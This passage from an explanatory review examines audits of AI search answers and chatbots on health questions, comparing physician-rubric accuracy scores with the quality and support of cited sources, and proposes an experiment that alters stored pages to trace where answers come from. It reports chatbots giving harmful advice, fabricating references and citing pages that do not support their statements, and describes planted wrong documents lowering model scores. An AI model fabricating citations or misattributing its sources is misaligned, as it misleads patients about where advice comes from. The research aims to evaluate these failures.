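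Suppose a reply about the missed tablet earns 8 points for saying to skip yesterday's tablet, 5 for saying to take this evening's as usual, 4 for saying to call the clinic if it keeps happening, and 3 for saying to write down the missed dose, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose. The positive points add up to 20, so a reply that says only to skip yesterday's tablet scores 8/20, or 40%, although nothing in it is wrong. A reply that says to skip it and take two this evening scores (8 − 8)/20, or zero.

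GPT-4.1 decided, one criterion at a time, whether each Overview met it, and made 41,180 such decisions. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 38.2% of available points |
| Accuracy criteria | 54.2% |
| Completeness criteria | 21.6% |
| Contained an inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had anticipated | 22.2% of 2,065 Overviews |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 93.4% of 861 Overviews |
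| Sent people to emergency care with suitable urgency | 94.9% of 413 Overviews |

Most lost points came from omissions. Even on the accuracy criteria, 89% of the lost points were for missing content and 11% for errors.

The 22.2% covers only questions for which physicians had named a specific mistake to avoid, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. It comes to about 458 Overviews, or 13% of all those graded. Other Overviews may have contained mistakes that no physician had anticipated. The 22.2% also includes claims that were inaccurate but not dangerous. The general check was a poor substitute for the specific ones, since 28% of the Overviews that passed it contained one of the anticipated mistakes.

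The grader, GPT-4.1, has limits too. On 3,000 HealthBench replies that physicians had already graded, it agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that check covered only 34 general criteria shared by many conversations. About 85% of the criteria in the audit were each specific to one question, and the check didn't test how well GPT-4.1 judges those. When Chen and Maiga's team planted small errors in good answers, the same model missed most of them, so the 22.2% could be too low.

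The Overviews' low completeness may partly reflect their format. The physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot replies, which run longer than an Overview's average of 283 words, and longer Overviews scored somewhat higher. The questions were also longer than typical searches, but when the team repeated the analysis on short questions, the clinical score was nearly the same, at 39.6% instead of 39.3%.

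### Sources, support and accuracy in the same answers

Agnoli's team then compared each Overview's score for accuracy and completeness with the ratings of its sources and its share of supported statements. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

| Compared with accuracy and completeness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| JAMA score of the cited pages | −0.05 |
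| HONcode score of the cited pages | 0.10 |
| Share of statements with support | 0.01 |

None of these correlations is strong enough to help a reader pick out the better answers. The highest, 0.10, accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result is striking but calls for caution, because the scores mostly measure what an answer leaves out, while support measures only what it says. An Overview could copy three sentences from the NHS and still lose most of its points for omitting the rest. It would be more informative to compare support in the roughly 458 Overviews that made an anticipated error with support in those that avoided one.

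Measurement error also pushes correlations towards zero. Each Overview's support rate is based on about four checkable statements, which HallOumi judged imperfectly, and GPT-4.1's decisions add noise to the other variable. A modest real correlation could therefore appear much smaller, although a strong one would probably still have shown up. On short questions, the correlation with support was 0.06, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

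The comparison with uncited Overviews involves different mixes of questions. Uncited Overviews were more common on high-risk questions, which scored well because the emergency questions among them earned many points, and on complex questions, which scored badly. Equal average scores could therefore hide a difference in either direction.

### Five chatbots and two newer tests

Poor references and poor answers can occur together. Houston (2026) reported in a June Irish Times column, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question*, that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The chatbots and the figure match those in an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues that BMJ Open published in April.

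In February 2025, Tiller's team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), two experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

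Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, BMJ Group reports. Out of 250 questions, they refused only two. Reference lists were on average 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate one. (BMJ Group also attributes 29 highly problematic answers to Grok alone. That would leave 20 for the other four together, which is hard to square with its statement that quality did not differ significantly among the five.)

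These rates don't describe everyday use, because Tiller's team designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on tracing the sources of health information, notes that this limits what the audit shows about routine questions. Newer versions have also replaced all five models, which PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists as ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022, and Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, all from the second half of 2024. The references and the answers were both poor, but this doesn't show that bad references caused the bad answers, since a weak model may produce both.

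Two small tests of newer models suggest that an answer's accuracy does not always match the rating of its sources. One of them, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made an inaccurate or misleading statement in 4 of 11 answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none, and no answer contained potentially harmful advice. The title's criticism is about transparency and readability, which are separate from accuracy.

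Some newer models still had problems with references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek's were fabricated. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

### Why support and accuracy might come apart

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the Overviews may come mainly from Gemini's weights rather than the retrieved pages. That would explain why Overviews without citations did as well as those with them. It also fits Kim's study, where GPT-4o's statements were almost always factual even when the citation was irrelevant.

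But retrieved text clearly affects models' answers. Passages lowered GPT-5.4's score on the JAMA cases by five points, which could not have happened if it had answered from its weights alone. In HealthContradict, a single wrong document lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 38 points. Google's system may instruct Gemini differently, so Gemini could still answer mostly from its weights, but it would be odd for a search product to be that much less sensitive to its own search results.

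Another possibility is that the system writes the answer first and looks for matching pages afterwards. The cited pages would then have no influence on the text, which would break the link between citations and accuracy. But a system that searched for pages to back up a finished sentence should find ones that do, so support would be high. Support of 47% or 57% suggests that if Google works this way, it matches pages by topic without checking whether they support the answer. Poor citation can also happen when the passages come first. Kim's team found that GPT-4o cited irrelevant passages more often than relevant ones, and left about half of the relevant ones uncited, even though all 16 were in its input.

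The checklists may also be measuring the wrong things, as the example of the clinic's blog suggests. Agnoli and colleagues think the slightly negative result for the JAMA items may reflect consumer health sites and blogs that carefully name their authors. This probably explains the weak link between page ratings and accuracy, but not the findings on support, which HallOumi scored from the text of the pages without any checklist.

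The team also raises the possibility that the pages themselves may be out of date or lack the advice physicians agree on. An Overview that accurately reflected such a page would be fully supported by its source but still score low. Missing advice in particular seems likely, since a page written for general readers need not cover everything a physician would want to tell a particular patient.

#### The whitelisting result

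In the neurology study, restricting the search raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 18 percentage points, with the same models and questions. This suggests that sources matter more than the Overviews audit implies.

The two results are compatible because the neurology team changed whether the search reached the guidelines behind the questions, which the checklists don't measure. In Agnoli's comparison, the cited pages differed in whether they had a byline, a date or a disclosure, and nobody measured whether they contained what the physicians wanted. Kim's results fit this explanation. Must-have facts appeared in more of GPT-4o's answers when the model had found and cited the evidence for them, and in fewer when it had not.

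The gain from whitelisting is good evidence that the content of the retrieved pages affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the publisher's reputation does.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Agnoli and colleagues propose comparing the Overviews with answers Gemini gives without retrieval. This would show whether retrieval changes the answers, but not whether the cited pages caused the changes.

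Researchers could test whether a model's answer depends on the pages its search returns by storing those pages, changing one fact in them, and having the same model answer again. For the warfarin question, they might replace the advice to skip yesterday's tablet with advice to take it, in a test that no patient sees. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Change to the stored pages | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
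|---|---|---|
| Alter the fact on every page | The model is answering from its weights | The model is using the pages |
| Alter it only on the page the answer cited | The citation was not the source | The citation was the source |
| Remove the author, date and references but keep the facts | These features don't affect the answer | The model gives weight to signs of credibility |

Together, the first two rows can show that a model cited the wrong page. If changing a fact on every page changes the answer, but changing it only on the cited page does not, the model took the fact from another page in the search results.

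The third row tests how the features affect the model, not whether they predict good content. To test whether they do, clinicians would have to check the facts on a sample of pages and compare their verdicts with the checklist scores. The sample would need a wider range of pages than the Overviews audit, where the two groups differed by only 0.06 points on the JAMA items.

A final condition would be the test that the neurology team suggested. It would restrict the search to European guidelines for the American questions, and the graders would accept either American or European advice as correct.

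In this experiment, a model may reject an altered fact because it is implausible, as GPT-4o did with nearly two-thirds of the wrong documents in HealthContradict. An unchanged answer would then reflect good judgement as much as reliance on the weights. Using facts that no model could know, such as an invented hospital's rule on missed doses, would avoid this problem but be less informative about ordinary questions. Outside researchers could run the full experiment on their own model with a stored search index, but only Google could run it on the Overviews, because outsiders can't choose which pages Google gives to Gemini.
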